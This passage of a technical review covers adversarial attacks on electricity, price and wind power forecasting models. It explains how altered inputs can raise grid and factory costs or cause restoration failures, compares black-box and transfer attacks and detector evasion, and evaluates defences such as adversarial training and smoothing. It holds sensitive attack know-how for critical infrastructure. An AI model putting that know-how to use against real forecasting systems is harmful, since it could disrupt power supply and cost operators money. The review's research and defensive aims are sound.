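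With a 3 per cent budget, the attack hardly changed the cost of most hours. It raised the cost sharply in some, mainly between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand and prices were high, and lowered it in others, mainly around 7:00 to 8:00. An attacker who maximises forecast error does not distinguish between these hours, but one who wanted to raise costs could have skipped the hours in which the attack did not raise them.

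Li and colleagues also simulated a large battery, which was most useful when over-forecasts and under-forecasts alternated, because it could store the surplus from one hour and release it in another. If an attacker always pushed the forecast in the same direction, the battery would stay full or empty and would probably help much less.

### Small errors after a blackout

After a blackout, operators reconnect a damaged network in stages and must keep supply and load balanced throughout. Chao and colleagues simulated this process on a standard test network split into four microgrids, each with its own power sources. An LSTM and a combined CNN-LSTM forecast the load from 72 hours of past data. The untargeted attack altered a few weather readings to push the forecast as far as possible from a reference load.

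The plan for each stage relied on the attacked forecast, and the researchers then checked whether the plan would work with the actual load. The table lists the three stages that failed this check and two that passed.

| Microgrid and stage | Forecast load (kW) | Actual load (kW) | Gap as share of actual load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microgrid 4, stage 1 | 648 | 669 | 3.1% too low | Restored |
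| Microgrid 4, stage 2 | 2,822 | 2,844 | 0.8% too low | Failed |
| Microgrid 2, stage 2 | 2,421 | 2,418 | 0.1% too high | Restored |
| Microgrid 2, stage 3 | 3,004 | 3,013 | 0.3% too low | Failed |
| Microgrid 3, stage 3 | 1,469 | 1,475 | 0.4% too low | Failed |

In microgrid 4, a gap of 21 kilowatts did no harm in the first stage, but a gap of 22 kilowatts made the second stage fail. Chao and colleagues attribute the failure to a limit on how much the power sources that balance the microgrid could change their output. The model applied this limit from the second stage on, to prevent large swings in the grid's frequency. In the first stage, those sources could supply any amount up to their maximum.

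The attack left 81 per cent of microgrid 4's load unrestored, compared with 22 per cent in microgrid 2 and 1 per cent in microgrid 3. Microgrid 1 recovered fully. The forecast was too low in all three failed stages, so an attacker who wanted to cause a failure would have good reason to push the forecast down.

Forecast error was again an unreliable guide to harm. PGD caused much smaller forecast errors than the researchers' attack, which altered only the ten most influential weather readings at each step. Yet in microgrid 4, PGD left 86 per cent of the load unrestored, slightly more than their attack did. The comparison is not quite fair, because their attack altered only four readings per step in that microgrid, while PGD altered 72.

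The failures also depended on the plans' small margins. The gaps that caused them were all below 1 per cent, smaller than the Swiss forecaster's average error without any attack. The load of a few buildings is usually harder to forecast than a country's. The study assumes the clean forecast is accurate, but in practice ordinary forecast errors might make the same plans fail. The simulation also held most power sources at their planned output, which left the operator little room to correct a mistake.

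### Moving production to cheap hours

Some factories can save money by using more electricity when it is cheap. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) compares an untargeted and a targeted attack, under the same budgets, on the price forecasts such factories rely on. A CNN predicts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and forecasts of load, wind and solar power. The attacker can alter all these inputs, but the researchers removed physically impossible changes, such as solar power at night.

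The untargeted attack pushes the prices away from the clean forecast. To avoid a zero gradient at the start, Kortmann and Cramer add a little random noise to the reference. The targeted attack aims at an exaggerated mirror image of the clean forecast $\hat y_t$:

$$y_{adv,t}=\mu-3(\hat y_t-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the day's mean predicted price. Expensive hours then look cheap and cheap hours look expensive.

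On data from November 2024, the mirror attack cost more than the untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack changed the price forecasts two to three times as much by both mean squared and mean absolute error. At the largest budget, half a standard deviation, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible simulated plants, while under the untargeted attack all of them kept more than 70 per cent.

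The plant's fixed daily production explains most of the difference. In the simplest version of the model, it also fixes the plant's total electricity use, $Q$. Let $p_t$ be the electricity used in hour $t$. If an attack adds the same amount $k$ to every predicted price, the expected bill becomes

$$\sum_t(\hat y_t+k)\,p_t=\sum_t\hat y_t\,p_t+kQ$$

The extra $kQ$ is the same for every possible schedule, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The untargeted attack tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down, which makes the error large but barely affects the schedule. Kortmann and Cramer note that multiplying all prices by the same positive number also leaves the best schedule unchanged, but adding a constant is closer to what they saw in the attacked forecasts.

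Suppose a plant has to use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours, with between 0.5 and 1.5 in each. The actual prices per megawatt-hour are €40 and €60, so the best schedule uses 1.5 megawatt-hours in the first hour and costs €90. A forecast of €140 and €160 has an RMSE of €100 and leads to the same schedule. A forecast of €51 and €49 has an RMSE of €11, but it reverses the schedule and raises the bill to €110, which is more than the €100 it would cost to use 1 megawatt-hour in each hour.

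Kortmann and Cramer also modelled four industrial plants that use electrolysis. The table shows how much each plant saved in November 2024 by following the price forecast instead of running steadily, and how much the mirror attack added to its bill.

| Plant | Savings without attack | Added cost, budget 0.1 | Added cost, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
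| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Kortmann and Cramer regard 0.1 as the largest budget at which a person might not notice the altered data. At that level, the mirror attack cut savings by only about 4 to 7 per cent. At 0.5, it cut them by about 75 per cent at the copper plant and 132 per cent at the aluminium plant, which would have done better by ignoring prices. The untargeted attack cut each plant's savings by less than 40 per cent even at 0.5.

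The damage also depended on the season. When the researchers repeated the largest mirror attack on the most flexible plant for every month of 2024, the plant kept some of its savings in summer, but they fell to around zero in winter. Solar power gives summer prices a strong daily pattern, which was hard for the attack to reverse.

Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed target could cause larger losses than these. The mirror image is a simple guess at what would mislead the factory, and it does not account for the factory's storage or how quickly it can change production.

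### No comparison of all three goals

None of these studies compares the costs of all three attack goals using the same forecaster and budget. Kortmann and Cramer did not test a semi-targeted attack, and the studies that measured how attacks on load forecasts affect a decision each tested only one goal. Heinrich and colleagues tested all three on wind power, but they measured the effect on the forecasts, not on any decision.

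Which attack costs most probably depends on the decision. Pushing a whole day's forecast down could be disastrous for an operator choosing which generators to start, but the same attack on a price forecast would hardly affect a factory that only compares one hour with another. Changing how the hours rank by price would harm the factory more, even if the average error stayed small. A comparison of the three attack goals would need to cover several kinds of decision. It would also need an attack that maximises cost directly, like Farhat's attack on regret, to show how much harm is possible within the perturbation budget.

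## What must the attacker know and control?

Most of the large errors in these experiments came from attackers who had the model's gradients and could compute separate input changes for each forecast. Often they also knew the true outcome in advance. A real attacker would rarely have all three advantages, and the effect of losing one can vary greatly with the attacker's goal.

### Attacks through queries alone

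Zhang and colleagues gave two black-box methods access to a model's forecasts but not its parameters. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) replaces the gradient with measured slopes. The attacker raises one reading slightly and queries the model, then lowers the same reading and queries it again. If $g$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, $e_i$ changes only reading $i$, and $\mu$ is a small number, then

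$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{g(x+\mu e_i)-g(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu}$$

The attacker then updates the input as in PGD. With 128 readings, one full gradient takes 256 queries. Zhang and colleagues limited ZOO to 500 queries, too few for two full gradients, while PGD used 300 exact gradients. This limit may be a large part of why ZOO was the weakest of their methods.

The other method, the simple black-box attack (SimBA), doesn't estimate a gradient at all:

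1. Pick a random direction that the attack has not yet used, such as a change to a single reading.
2. Take a small step in that direction and query the model.
3. Keep the step if it brings the attacker closer to the goal. If it doesn't, try the opposite step.
4. If neither step helps, leave the input as it was and pick another direction.

In the two-hour example, with steps of 0.1, raising the first input moves the forecast from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.7). An untargeted attacker keeps this change because it takes the forecast further from the clean one. Raising the second input then gives (0.9, 0.9), the worst forecast the budget allows. This takes two queries in addition to the one for the clean forecast. SimBA compares forecasts for inputs a whole step apart, so it also avoids the zero gradient that can keep PGD from moving away from the clean forecast.

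The table gives average RED for six foundation models. The untargeted scores are averages over eight datasets, and the targeted scores are averages over the five whole-curve targets (flipping, halving, doubling and two rates of drift).

| Model | Untargeted: PGD | Untargeted: SimBA | Targeted: PGD | Targeted: SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
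| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 | – | 0.50 |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 | – | −0.03 |

TimesFM's untargeted RED ranged from 14.6 to 48.8 under PGD and from 1.0 to 4.0 under SimBA, which does not use gradients. On average, its error under attack was about 34 times the clean error with PGD and about three times with SimBA. The targeted attack weakened much less, moving the forecast 55 per cent of the way to the target with SimBA, compared with 69 per cent with PGD. Halving or doubling a forecast requires far less movement than PGD's untargeted attacks produced, so a weaker method could still move the forecast much of the way to the target. On Moirai, the targeted attack weakened more than the untargeted one. Removing gradients reduced progress towards the target by about two thirds and untargeted damage by a little over half.

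SimBA hurt TimeMoE more than PGD did on all eight datasets. The zero gradient at the clean forecast cannot fully explain this, because SimBA also beat PGD in targeted attacks, where the gradient is nonzero from the start. The result fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradient. A model can therefore score well against PGD because its gradient is uninformative, even though its forecasts are still easy to change. TabPFN-TS has no usable gradient, yet SimBA moved its forecasts almost as far towards the targets as it moved those of TimesFM. The forecasts of Chronos, which also sorts readings into bins, hardly moved towards the targets.

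SimBA had little success with local targets. It closed 19 per cent of the distance when the target shifted half of TimesFM's forecast, and every other average was negative. UniTS had an average RED of about −5 when the target shifted a quarter of the forecast. But SimBA keeps only steps that improve its objective, so the squared distance to the target should never grow, and RED should never fall below −1 for a constant shift of that length. The code or the scoring probably differed from the published description. UniTS had similar scores under PGD, so those are doubtful too.

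Zhang and colleagues did not test semi-targeted attacks. Their black-box attacker is fairly well informed, since he sees the exact input, can submit many altered copies of it and receives the full numerical forecast for each.

### Perturbations from a substitute model

An attacker who cannot query the target can compute the perturbation on a substitute model. *GENADA* (2026), which develops a black-box attack on time-series classifiers, explains that this can work because models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions, so a change that increases one model's loss often increases another's.

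Su and colleagues tested this on forecasters, with untargeted attacks only. They used each of their four models in turn as a substitute for the other three. The table shows the average rise in mean squared error under their own attack, which gives each reading a single false value.

| Data | Target's own gradients | Substitute's gradients | Share of damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 10.9% | 6.5% | 59% |
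| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.0% | 31% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |

The attack's effect depended on the substitute model. On electricity consumption data, perturbations computed on SegRNN raised the other models' error by 11.4 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for those computed on iTransformer. On traffic data, SegRNN's error fell slightly whichever substitute the attacker used.

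The attacks that most damage one model may barely affect others. When Su and colleagues let the gradient-based attacks give the same reading different values in different windows, attacks computed on TimesNet raised TimesNet's error on the traffic data by 60 to 105 per cent. The same perturbations changed the other three models' error by less than 1 per cent on average, and sometimes reduced it.

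These attackers trained their substitute models on the same data as the target model, with the same input length and horizon. An attacker with different data would probably do worse. Targeted attacks may also transfer less well than untargeted ones, because the substitute would have to predict both the direction and the size of the change in the target model's forecast.

### One value for each reading

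An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every window can give the same reading several different false values. Su and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because a reading is fixed once it has been recorded.

The conflict arises, for example, in the wind forecaster that extends a straight line through the last two readings. Its forecast for three hours ahead is $4x_t-3x_{t-1}$, so each reading has a weight of 4 when it is the newest and −3 an hour later. An attacker who wants every forecast to be too high would need to raise a reading for the first forecast and lower the same reading for the next.

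Suppose that the wind is steady at 4 metres per second and the attacker can change each reading by 0.2. If the attacker can choose new values for each window, every forecast can rise by 1.4, to 5.4. If each reading has only one false value, with a change of $p_t$, the forecast shifts by

$$4p_t-3p_{t-1}$$

Over a long period, the average shift equals the average of $p_t$, which cannot exceed 0.2, so an attacker who wants high forecasts loses six sevenths of the effect. An untargeted attacker can still cause errors as large as before by alternating changes of +0.2 and −0.2, which shift the forecasts by +1.4 and −1.4 in turn. However, the forecast then jumps between 5.4 and 2.6 every hour, which someone would probably notice.

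To enforce consistency, Su and colleagues assign one change to each timestamp and add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it:

$$g_t=\sum_{i:\,t\in\text{window }i}\frac{\partial\mathcal L_i}{\partial x_t}$$

The attack takes ten small steps in the direction of the combined gradient's sign, with momentum from earlier steps.

Su and colleagues measured how much this restriction weakens an attack for one model and one dataset, TimesNet on traffic. Their consistent attack raised the error by 15.5 per cent, while the gradient-based attacks without the restriction raised it by 60 to 105 per cent. The consistent attack therefore did between a seventh and a quarter as much damage, though a better method under the same restriction might do more.

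All these attacks aimed to increase the error. The closest to a semi-targeted attack was a method by Jiao and colleagues, which pushes each forecast up or down according to a trained classifier's prediction. Without the consistency restriction, it raised TimesNet's error by 105 per cent, as much as any attack that used the true outcome, so not knowing the future need not be a serious handicap. The rise was only 1.2 per cent with the restriction. This fits the straight-line example but is weak evidence, because the researchers enforced consistency by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes to each reading.

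The restriction also matters less in some settings. If an operator makes one forecast a day from 96 hourly readings, each reading appears in only four windows. An attacker who wants to alter only one forecast faces no conflict between windows. Weather services regularly revise their predictions for a given hour, so the altered wind speeds in Heinrich and colleagues' study could change from one forecast to the next without contradicting any fixed record.

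### Attacking as the data arrive

A consistent attack may still be impossible to carry out in real time. In Su and colleagues' method, the change to a reading depends on every window that contains it, including windows that are not yet complete. With 96 input steps and a 96-step horizon, the calculation uses true values up to 191 steps after the reading, which is almost eight days for hourly data.

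INTARG, by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, is an untargeted white-box attack designed to run on incoming data. The attacker can see only a fixed-size buffer of recent readings. The researchers used the first 75 per cent of the initial buffer to train a CNN that forecasts the next reading, and the rest to calibrate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. They tested the attack on minute-by-minute electricity data from one household and from 25 homes in Austin, Texas, in the Pecan Street database.

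At each step, the attacker compares the width of the current interval with recent widths. If the current interval is among the widest 10 per cent or so, the attacker alters the input with FGSM, the basic iterative method or a variant with momentum. Otherwise the attacker leaves the input unchanged. The perturbation budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on data scaled from 0 to 1.

The abstract reports that INTARG increased the prediction error up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. This figure compares INTARG with an attack that does not select its moments, at a similar attack rate, rather than with clean forecasts. The largest ratio came from the basic iterative method on the Pecan Street data at a budget of 0.05, where the RMSE was 0.241 for INTARG and 0.100 for the other attack. For the same method on the household data, the ratio fell from 2.17 at the smallest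 budget to 1.08 at the largest.

INTARG's choice of when to attack is also a problem. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say that wide intervals indicate high confidence, which contradicts the usual interpretation and their own explanation that intervals widen in noisy periods. INTARG therefore seems to attack when the model is least certain. The forecasts at those moments would probably be poor even without an attack, and the published results do not include that unattacked error.

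The effect of the budget suggests that much of INTARG's error was present before the attack, and that INTARG may be better at finding bad forecasts than at making forecasts worse. Under FGSM on the household data, tripling the budget raised INTARG's RMSE by only 0.044, from 0.253 to 0.297, but raised the non-selective attack's by 0.120, from 0.117 to 0.237. Extrapolating both trends linearly to a budget of zero gives rough estimates of 0.23 for INTARG and 0.06 for the non-selective attack. In five of the six combinations of dataset and method, the larger budget added more error to the non-selective attack than to INTARG.

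It is also unclear whether INTARG would satisfy Su and colleagues' consistency rule. If it alters a whole window at one step and leaves the next window clean, the readings that the two windows share change and then return to their original values.

Zhang and colleagues ranked input positions by the size of their gradients and found that the readings closest to the forecast period were usually the most sensitive. An attacker working in real time may therefore need to control only the newest data.

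### Inconspicuous inputs and believable forecasts

A victim might notice an attack because either the input or the forecast looks wrong. Heinrich and colleagues warn that untargeted attacks may be easy to recognise from the forecast. None of these studies tested this claim by having people or a detector judge forecasts from all three kinds of attack.

The wind power results support the claim for one model only. The untargeted attack must have made many of the CNN's forecasts implausibly high. But it raised the LSTM's average error by only about a fifth, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary forecasting error. An untargeted attack is more conspicuous the further it can move the forecasts. A semi-targeted attacker can keep the forecast within a believable band, but needs to know which values would look normal at the time. A targeted forecast is only as believable as the chosen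 curve, and a zigzag in wind power could look odder than a forecast that is simply too high.

A believable forecast does not make the altered input harder to detect. Researchers often try to hide the input changes by keeping them small or few. Feng and colleagues claim that Fre-CW, which adds a frequency term to the loss, is also stealthier. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting*, limit the number of input values that the attacker changes. But the victim usually has no original for comparison, so detection depends on whether the altered data look unusual next to past data, related measurements or another copy of the same reading. If an attack gives different values to copies of the same reading, comparing the copies can expose it, however small the changes are.

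Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues ran a detector that looks for unusual geometry around each input in the model's internal representation. Its F1-score was lower for INTARG than for the non-selective attack in all 18 comparisons, ranging from 0.02 to 0.27 for INTARG and from 0.24 to 0.60 for the other attack. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.18 if a tenth of the inputs are attacked, so theirs was of little use against INTARG. They say it still caught a large share of the attacks but raised many false alarms. That cannot be true of the lowest score, 0.018, because at the same attack rate a detector with that score catches at most about a tenth of the attacks.

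Liang and colleagues report a favourable balance between damage and stealth for their wind power attack, which is also designed to evade a detector. Their method is a form of PGD, so the attacker needs the detector's gradients as well as the forecaster's, a stronger assumption than white-box access to the forecaster alone. The attack disguises only the input, so the forecast could still look absurd. To disguise both, an attacker would have to add a band or a believable target curve for the forecast to the objective, which would probably reduce the damage further.

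## Do defences against one kind of attack stop the others?

The operator of a forecasting model rarely knows what an attacker will want. A defence that only prevents large errors might still let someone steer the forecast into a plausible range or along a chosen curve. To test this, Heinrich and colleagues trained both of their wind power models to resist untargeted attacks, then tested them against all three kinds of attack.

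### Training on attacked data

The method they used, adversarial training, chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the untargeted attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the data $\mathcal D$, except that the model now sees attacked inputs. The modeller proceeds as follows:

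1. Take a batch of training windows.
2. Run untargeted PGD on each window against the current model.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered inputs, with the true output as the correct answer.
4. Compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones no longer fit the changed model.

Heinrich and colleagues trained only on altered inputs, using the same budget and number of PGD steps (100) as in their tests. Each step requires its own gradient, so this training takes roughly 100 times as much computation as usual.

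A linear model with one output shows why such training might also help against other goals. The worst perturbation moves the forecast away from the truth by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\big|w\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big|=\big|w\cdot x-y\big|+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore keeps down both the clean error and the sum of the absolute weights, which limits how far any attacker can move the forecast. It would strongly penalise the chessboard pattern of weights, for example, because that pattern raises the second term from 9 to 32 percentage points. No such formula exists for a deep network, so the modeller has to rely on PGD to find the maximum.

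### What it did for the wind power models

The table gives RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, none | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| CNN, random noise | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| CNN, untargeted PGD | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| LSTM, none | 12.90 | 13.24 |
| LSTM, random noise | 13.01 | 13.29 |
| LSTM, untargeted PGD | 15.30 | 14.99 |

The CNN's PRS under untargeted attack rose from 0.05 to 0.82. The LSTM's rose only from 0.79 to 0.84, and slightly more than half of the improvement in its error ratio came from its higher error on clean data.

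Adversarial training made both models less accurate on clean data. Kortmann and Cramer describe the same trade-off in an earlier study of solar forecasts. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If untargeted attackers alter a share $p$ of the CNN's forecasts, its average error is about $5.24+40.94p$ after ordinary training and $6.22+1.55p$ after adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore better for the CNN once more than 2.5 per cent of forecasts are attacked, and for the LSTM once more than half are.

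The next table shows how the adversarially trained models performed against each goal.

| Attack | CNN: PRS | CNN: DRS | CNN: TARS | LSTM: PRS | LSTM: DRS | LSTM: TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.82 | – | – | 0.84 | – | – |
| Semi-targeted, low | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Semi-targeted, medium | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Semi-targeted, high | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
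| Semi-targeted, very high | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Targeted, rising | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Targeted, falling | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Targeted, constant | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Targeted, zigzag | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training on untargeted attacks clearly protected the CNN against semi-targeted and targeted attacks. Its TARS had been at most 0.10 before this training. Afterwards, at least three quarters of the windows had a TARS above 0.55 for each target curve. If every window responded alike, targeted attacks now moved the forecast only about 10 to 14 per cent of the way to the target curve. Heinrich and colleagues still found individual windows in which a targeted attack succeeded.

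The medium band remained the easiest target for the attacker, probably because the clean forecast was often already close to it. For example, a clean forecast of 22 per cent of capacity needs to rise by only 3 percentage points to enter a band that starts at 25 per cent. Adversarial training makes it difficult to shift a forecast by a large amount, but an attacker may still be able to shift it by a small one.

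As another way to protect regional forecasts, Heinrich and colleagues suggest forecasting individual farms with robust models and scaling the results up to the region. They did not test whether this would be as accurate as using weather maps.

### The attacks that untargeted PGD missed

The test of the adversarially trained CNN was flawed, because PGD must have missed many of the worst untargeted perturbations. An exact untargeted attack would have the lowest PRS for its budget. The untargeted attack had a PRS of 0.82, but seven of the eight semi-targeted and targeted attacks had lower values, between 0.61 and 0.79. Chance cannot explain the gap, because all the attacks used the same models and test windows, and an exact untargeted attack would do at least as much harm as the others in every window. On the ordinary CNN, only the attack on the very high band did more harm than the untargeted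 attack, with a PRS of 0.03 compared with 0.05, but scores this close to zero leave little room for differences.

A likely explanation, which Heinrich and colleagues did not test, is that untargeted PGD pushes each forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. For a single forecast value, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_x(\hat y-y)^2=2(\hat y-y)\,\nabla_x\hat y$$

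If the forecast is too low, the factor $\hat y-y$ is negative, and every step lowers the forecast further.

Suppose the CNN forecasts 0.10 when the true output is 0.12, and its forecasts cannot go below 0. PGD pushes the forecast down, which raises the error from 0.02 to at most 0.12. If the attacker could push the forecast up to 0.40, the error would be 0.28, but PGD does not push it up because the error would first fall to zero at 0.12. An attack aimed at a high curve or band pushes the forecast up from the first step.

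More generally, let $e$ be the existing error, $d$ the distance that the attack can push the forecast in the direction of that error, and $u$ the distance it can push it the other way. The other way does more harm if $u-e>d+e$, or

$$u>d+2e$$

The LSTM's clean error averages about 13 points, so $u$ would typically have to exceed $d$ by about 26 points. This may be why the untargeted attack still harmed the LSTM most, both before and after adversarial training. The CNN has many more windows with small errors, and PRS weights those windows heavily.

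Untargeted PGD can also miss a stronger attack when a forecast is too high in some hours and too low in others. In the two-hour example, suppose the true values are (0.55, 0.65) and the clean forecast is (0.6, 0.6). Untargeted PGD raises the first value, which is already too high, and lowers the second, which is already too low. It ends at (0.7, 0.5), with an RMSE of 0.15. A targeted attack aimed at (0.9, 0.9) has an RMSE of 0.30, because this forecaster's outputs are much easier to move together than apart. The same may be true of the CNN, whose forecasts for neighbouring hours share four of their five weather maps.

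The problem may also have weakened the defence. If PGD rarely pushed a forecast past the true value to the other side, the CNN was rarely trained on such perturbations and would have learned little resistance to them. That would explain why the gap was much clearer after adversarial training. Alternatively, the training may have made the gradient near clean inputs less informative, which would weaken PGD without making the model equally robust.

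A random start does not reliably solve the problem. In the two-hour example, it would lead PGD to one of the two worst forecasts in seven cases out of eight. But random noise barely moved the CNN's forecasts, so a random start would usually leave them on the same side of the true values. This fits preliminary tests by Heinrich and colleagues, in which a random start made no significant difference.

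A better test would run PGD upwards, downwards and towards several target curves, then keep the most harmful result for each window. The adversarially trained CNN's average PRS in such a test could be no higher than 0.61. By the score's formula, this means its error would rise by at least 49 per cent on average, counting windows where the error fell as unchanged. The published RMSE of 7.77 is therefore only a lower limit on the error an attacker could cause. Modellers could also use the same set of attacks during training, but this would take several times as much computation.

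Other work also suggests caution about relying on a single gradient attack. Kortmann and Cramer point out that the basic iterative method takes steps towards a solution to the attacker's problem but does not solve it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) studies networks that carry information through time in a hidden state, and reports that "model-free" attacks caused at least 33 per cent more mean absolute error than PGD with a small step size. The small step size may partly explain PGD's weaker result. In the same paper, adversarial training with attacks constrained by a detector reduced the error under attack by up to 10 per cent.

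### A defence tested on untargeted attacks only

Krishan and colleagues tried two defences on their LSTMs. In the first, they added attacked examples to the training data. In the second, they ran each training step twice and perturbed the gradients in every layer before the second run. They tested both defences only against untargeted attacks, so their results do not show whether an attacker could still steer the forecasts.

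The table gives RMSE for the first defence when the basic iterative method is used for both training and testing. Errors under attack without the defence are shown as ranges because they depend on the budget.

| Data | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.076 | 0.129 to 0.458 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Hard disks | 0.072 | 0.134 to 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

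According to the abstract, the defences reduced RMSE by 72.41 per cent on the electricity data and 94.81 per cent on the hard-disk data. Those figures match a comparison of the average error under attack before the defence with the error on clean data after it. Comparing the average error under attack before and after the defence gives reductions of 67 and 95 per cent.

The hard-disk model's error on clean data also fell by more than 80%, which is hard to attribute to robustness. Adding attacked examples enlarges the training set, so the defended model may simply have learned the task better. A fairer comparison would give the undefended model the same amount of extra training.

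The second defence was less effective, with an RMSE of about 0.10 on the electricity data. On the hard-disk data, the versions that used FGSM had RMSEs of 0.142 and 0.146, worse than the undefended model's 0.124 under the smallest FGSM attack in the main tests, with a budget of 3. Krishan and colleagues think training with an average budget of 7 did not prepare the model for such a small attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained and tested their defence with only one budget, so they could not see such an effect.

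### Limiting how far a forecast can move

A guaranteed limit on how far an attack can move the forecast would limit all three kinds of attack. Suppose no allowed perturbation can move a forecast by more than an RMSE of $M$. If the clean error is $e$, the error under any attack is at most $e+M$, and a targeted attack can bring the forecast at most $M$ closer to its target curve. With a clean error of 5 points and a limit of 4, the error can't exceed 9 points, and a curve 30 points away will remain at least 26 points away. An attack might still move the forecast into a band only 3 points away.

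Randomised smoothing can provide such a limit. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, applied it to forecasters that return a probability distribution. The operator repeatedly adds random noise to the input and draws one forecast from the model each time. Together, these forecasts form the smoothed forecast. A small change to the original input has little effect on the range of noisy inputs, and therefore little effect on the smoothed forecast.

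The guarantee uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the average gap between the matching quantiles of two distributions. It measures the perturbation by its $L_2$ length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Let $G_x$ be the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast for one future step, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the added noise, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Yoon and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that

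$$\limsup_{\|\delta\|_2\to0}\frac{W_1(G_x,G_{x+\delta})}{\|\delta\|_2}\le\frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G_x(r))\big)\,dr$$

If the smoothed forecast is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the limit is $s/\sigma$. For example, with $s=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the forecast moves by at most 0.2 for each unit of perturbation length.

That would be useful for a model with few inputs. Changing eight wind speeds by 0.15 each gives a perturbation of length 0.42, which could move the forecast by at most about 8.5 per cent of capacity. Changing all 42,500 inputs to the CNN by 0.15 each gives a length of 31, and the limit becomes more than six times the country's installed capacity, so it gives no protection. These figures assume that the spread $s$ stays the same as the perturbation grows.

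Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, using exchange-rate, traffic and electricity data and daily series from a forecasting competition. For each perturbation budget, the attacker tried several target values and kept the perturbation that caused the largest error. This is close to the test that the wind power results show is needed. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and large attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under small ones. Training on randomly disturbed data reduced the error at all budgets and, to the researchers' surprise, also tended to improve accuracy on clean data. Combining the two sometimes worked best against large attacks.

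In another test, they appended one false reading to the series, between a tenth and ten times the true value. Training with noise kept the forecasts closer to those made before the false reading arrived. A version of smoothing that adds noise to the later steps often helped further when the reading was far from the true value. Neither test measured how close an attacker brought the forecast to a chosen curve.

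### Attacks through related series

An attacker may be able to change the forecast for a series without altering that series' history. For instance, the attacker could distort the forecast for one share price by influencing the prices of a few others. Liu, Park and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022), using DeepVAR, which forecasts ten related series together.

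Their main defence, called mini-max, trains the forecaster to resist perturbations from a second model, which learns to make the forecaster's error as large as possible. The test attacks instead push the forecast towards a chosen value far from the original. As in the wind power study, the researchers trained on an untargeted objective and tested on a different one, but they measured only the attacked forecaster's error.

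The table gives the weighted quantile loss, which measures error in probabilistic forecasts (lower is better). The deterministic attack alters a fixed set of series, while the probabilistic attack samples both the series and the changes from a learned distribution.

| Data and attack | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, none | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
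| Traffic, deterministic, up to 9 series | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Electricity, none | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, 1 series | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Electricity, deterministic, up to 9 series | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Electricity, probabilistic, up to 9 series | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

On the traffic data, mini-max training kept the error close to its level without an attack. It was much less reliable on the electricity data, where it cut the error by only 9 per cent under the largest deterministic attack. When the probabilistic attack could alter just one series, all three defences made the error worse.

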